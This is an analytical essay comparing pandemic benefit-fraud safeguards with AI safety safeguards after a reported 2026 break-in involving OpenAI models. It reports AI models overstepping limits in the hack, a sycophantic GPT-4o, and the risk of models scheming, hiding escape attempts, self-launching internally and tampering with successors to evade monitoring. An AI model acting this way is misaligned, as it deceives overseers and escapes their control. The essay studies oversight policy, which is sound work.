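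The benefit programmes could not wait even a few months for a safeguard to return, because half of the money for the three main pandemic unemployment programmes had gone out by the end of September 2020. The share of the exposure that comes before a safeguard returns matters more than how quickly it returns.

New AI safeguards also took months to arrive. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in on July 21, 2026, and by mid-August it was strengthening the safeguards on its most advanced models (Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, ten weeks after the disclosure (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety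 controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Marcus complains in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that AI companies face problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought". That describes these events well, but safeguards added afterward are too late only if most of the danger has passed. Pandemic spending was heaviest near the start, whereas the danger from AI is probably still growing. Amodei writes that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, most of the danger was still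 ahead when the new safeguards arrived.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that exposure doubles every six months and a company adds the missing check four months after its first failure. Over the three years following that failure, the share of exposure that falls in the unprotected months is:

(2^(4/6) − 1) ÷ (2^(36/6) − 1) ≈ 0.9 percent

If exposure stayed constant, the share would be 11 percent. In either case, a late check would still cover most of the danger. But this assumes the first failure is small enough to recover from and the new check works on later models.

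The second assumption may be the weaker one, because models are changing so fast. In an example from Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Anthropic's Claude was given the task of speeding up the code for training a small model, and made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A safeguard designed around the failures of one year's models may not work on the next year's.

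Even so, stronger models make some kinds of learning easier. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone in ways worth studying. Companies can also learn from one another's failures if they know the details. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

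### Whether the pressure is the same

AI companies have more reason to be careful than the state managers who ran benefit programs, because they risk their own reputations rather than public money. But the pandemic emergency ended, while competition between AI companies may not, so they may have no quiet period in which to restore any safeguards they drop.

Karpf doubts that companies will be careful enough. He says a race among a few companies "to win market share and attract investor cash" is likely to lead to the worst possible outcomes. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real", but he trusts recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, to reward good practice.

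Both could be right about different safeguards. Recruits and customers can reward a company for what they can see, such as a published policy or an outside evaluator. They could not react to the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, because they didn't know about them. Reputation therefore gives a company a strong reason to fix a failure once it is public, but a weaker one to spend time preventing a failure that may never become public. State managers in 2020 had a similar problem, because claimants complained about late payments at once, but much of the fraud stayed hidden until auditors looked for it.

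AI companies have added safeguards even though the race between them hasn't ended, so a quiet period may help but isn't essential. The most important similarity here between the two kinds of pressure is that speed brings an immediate reward, while the harm from a missing check comes later and often falls on someone else.

### Counting and undoing the damage

Benefit fraud leaves a payment record, so even years later auditors could sample claims from 2020 and estimate how much thieves had taken. But an AI company that did not monitor a training run may be unable to reconstruct everything the model did during it.

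Agencies recovered only a small share of the stolen money, but each dollar recovered reduced the loss by a dollar. It is harder to say what would repair the harm from a break-in. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against hacking, but no formula links that sum to the damage, and OpenAI was free to refuse.

Companies can withdraw some models much more easily than an agency can recover money. When a model runs only on a company's own computers, the company can shut it off or replace it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Checks before release therefore matter even more for models with public weights than checks before payment do for benefits.

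Public weights can also help defenders. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a Chinese model with public weights offered a defensive solution during the Hugging Face break-in. If its developer had kept the model private, attackers could not have copied it, but Hugging Face might not have had it either.

### Thieves outside and models inside

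Thieves attacked the benefit system from outside, but Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, warns that AI models could be "a new kind of insider threat". He is concerned about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals while appearing to help them.

If a model can scheme, giving testers more time may achieve less than restoring a benefit check would. The best benefit checks compared an applicant's statement with evidence the applicant did not control, such as a tax record. A test of an AI model relies on the model's own behaviour, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A scheming model could therefore behave well whether the test lasted a week or a month. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* argues that almost any AI would have a strong incentive to hide dangerous, unintended actions,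 so developers may find an escape attempt very hard to detect.

But AI companies have advantages that benefit agencies lacked. They can record what a model does, study its internal workings and put it through the same situation thousands of times. Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI uses some of this access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's staff will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the company's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour and whether it happens during internal use. They will also test the monitoring by examining whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind the behaviour.

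### Harm before release

An agency pays each benefit at a single moment, so a check just before payment can prevent the loss. Hobbhahn argues that the release of an AI model is no longer such a moment. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios.

His argument starts from how companies use their models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, points out that companies use their most advanced systems internally first. A model may therefore have tools and access to the company's computers long before the public can use it. If it has bad aims and enough skill, it can act on them during training or internal tests, so a check in the last weeks before release would come too late.

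Others made this argument before the break-in. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developers of powerful AI should have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, as people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must. Apollo Research warns, for example, that a model might set itself running inside the company without permission or tamper with the model that will replace it.

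Hobbhahn's organisation does this kind of early testing, so it would benefit if companies accepted his argument. But the break-in supports him, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for it.

His argument applies to models that misbehave by themselves. Release is still an important barrier against some other dangers. A criminal who wants a model's help with hacking usually has to wait until the model is available, and GPT-4o's flattery could reach the public only after OpenAI launched the update.

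A rule that only delayed release could increase the danger from models inside companies. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between a company's internal models and its public ones could be very harmful, and that once a model with bad aims has taken over AI research, a check before release will probably come too late. But a delay widens the gap only if the company keeps improving its internal models in the meantime, so a rule could avoid this by slowing development as well as release.

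State agencies must confirm every week that a person claiming unemployment insurance still qualifies, which is a closer parallel to this problem than the check before a first payment. Some proposals for AI would similarly repeat checks throughout a model's development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, though OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators assess companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

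OpenAI has put part of this approach into practice. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, after learning that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Repeated checks can catch problems that a single check would miss, but a company in a hurry also has more chances to skip one.

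### The argument that survives

A narrower argument holds despite these objections. Institutions tend to neglect checks that need experts' time when speed brings an immediate reward and the harm from a missing check comes later or falls on others. They lose some of these checks and never build others. This makes harm more likely or more severe, although heavy workloads and new kinds of problems also contribute. Institutions often act only after outsiders have seen the harm.

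AI companies work under these conditions, especially during training and internal use, where outsiders see the least. They will probably keep neglecting slow safeguards there until an incident exposes the neglect or someone with authority makes them act. Whether they act too late will depend on which comes first, a small, visible failure or a very large one.

The clearest evidence against this argument would be a company that, without a public failure to prompt it, delayed a profitable model to run slow tests while a rival was about to release its own. OpenAI's pause in 2026 doesn't qualify because it followed the break-in. Longer testing periods would also count if they came while competition was increasing. Outside testers could make testing periods easy to track by publishing how many days they had with each model.

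Incident records could provide evidence against the claim that missing checks cause much of the harm. If companies that monitored all their training had as many serious incidents as companies that did not, the checks would matter less than the claim implies. Researchers would have to account for the fact that companies with better monitoring discover more of their own incidents.

The accord's deadlines will provide some early evidence. Meeting the December date would prove little, because a company can hire an auditor quickly. A training run or launch delayed by an auditor's findings would be stronger evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on such decisions.

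Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, which went further than OpenAI's commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting those commitments and didn't mention Altman's promise. If OpenAI gives evaluators that access after the publicity has faded and while its rivals are still racing, it will show that public harm is not the only thing that makes companies improve their safeguards.

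The next recession will test the argument on benefit agencies themselves. Congress has left many of the best cross-checks optional, so states will be free to drop them again when claims surge. If most states keep running them anyway, pressure threatens safeguards less than the events of 2020 suggest.
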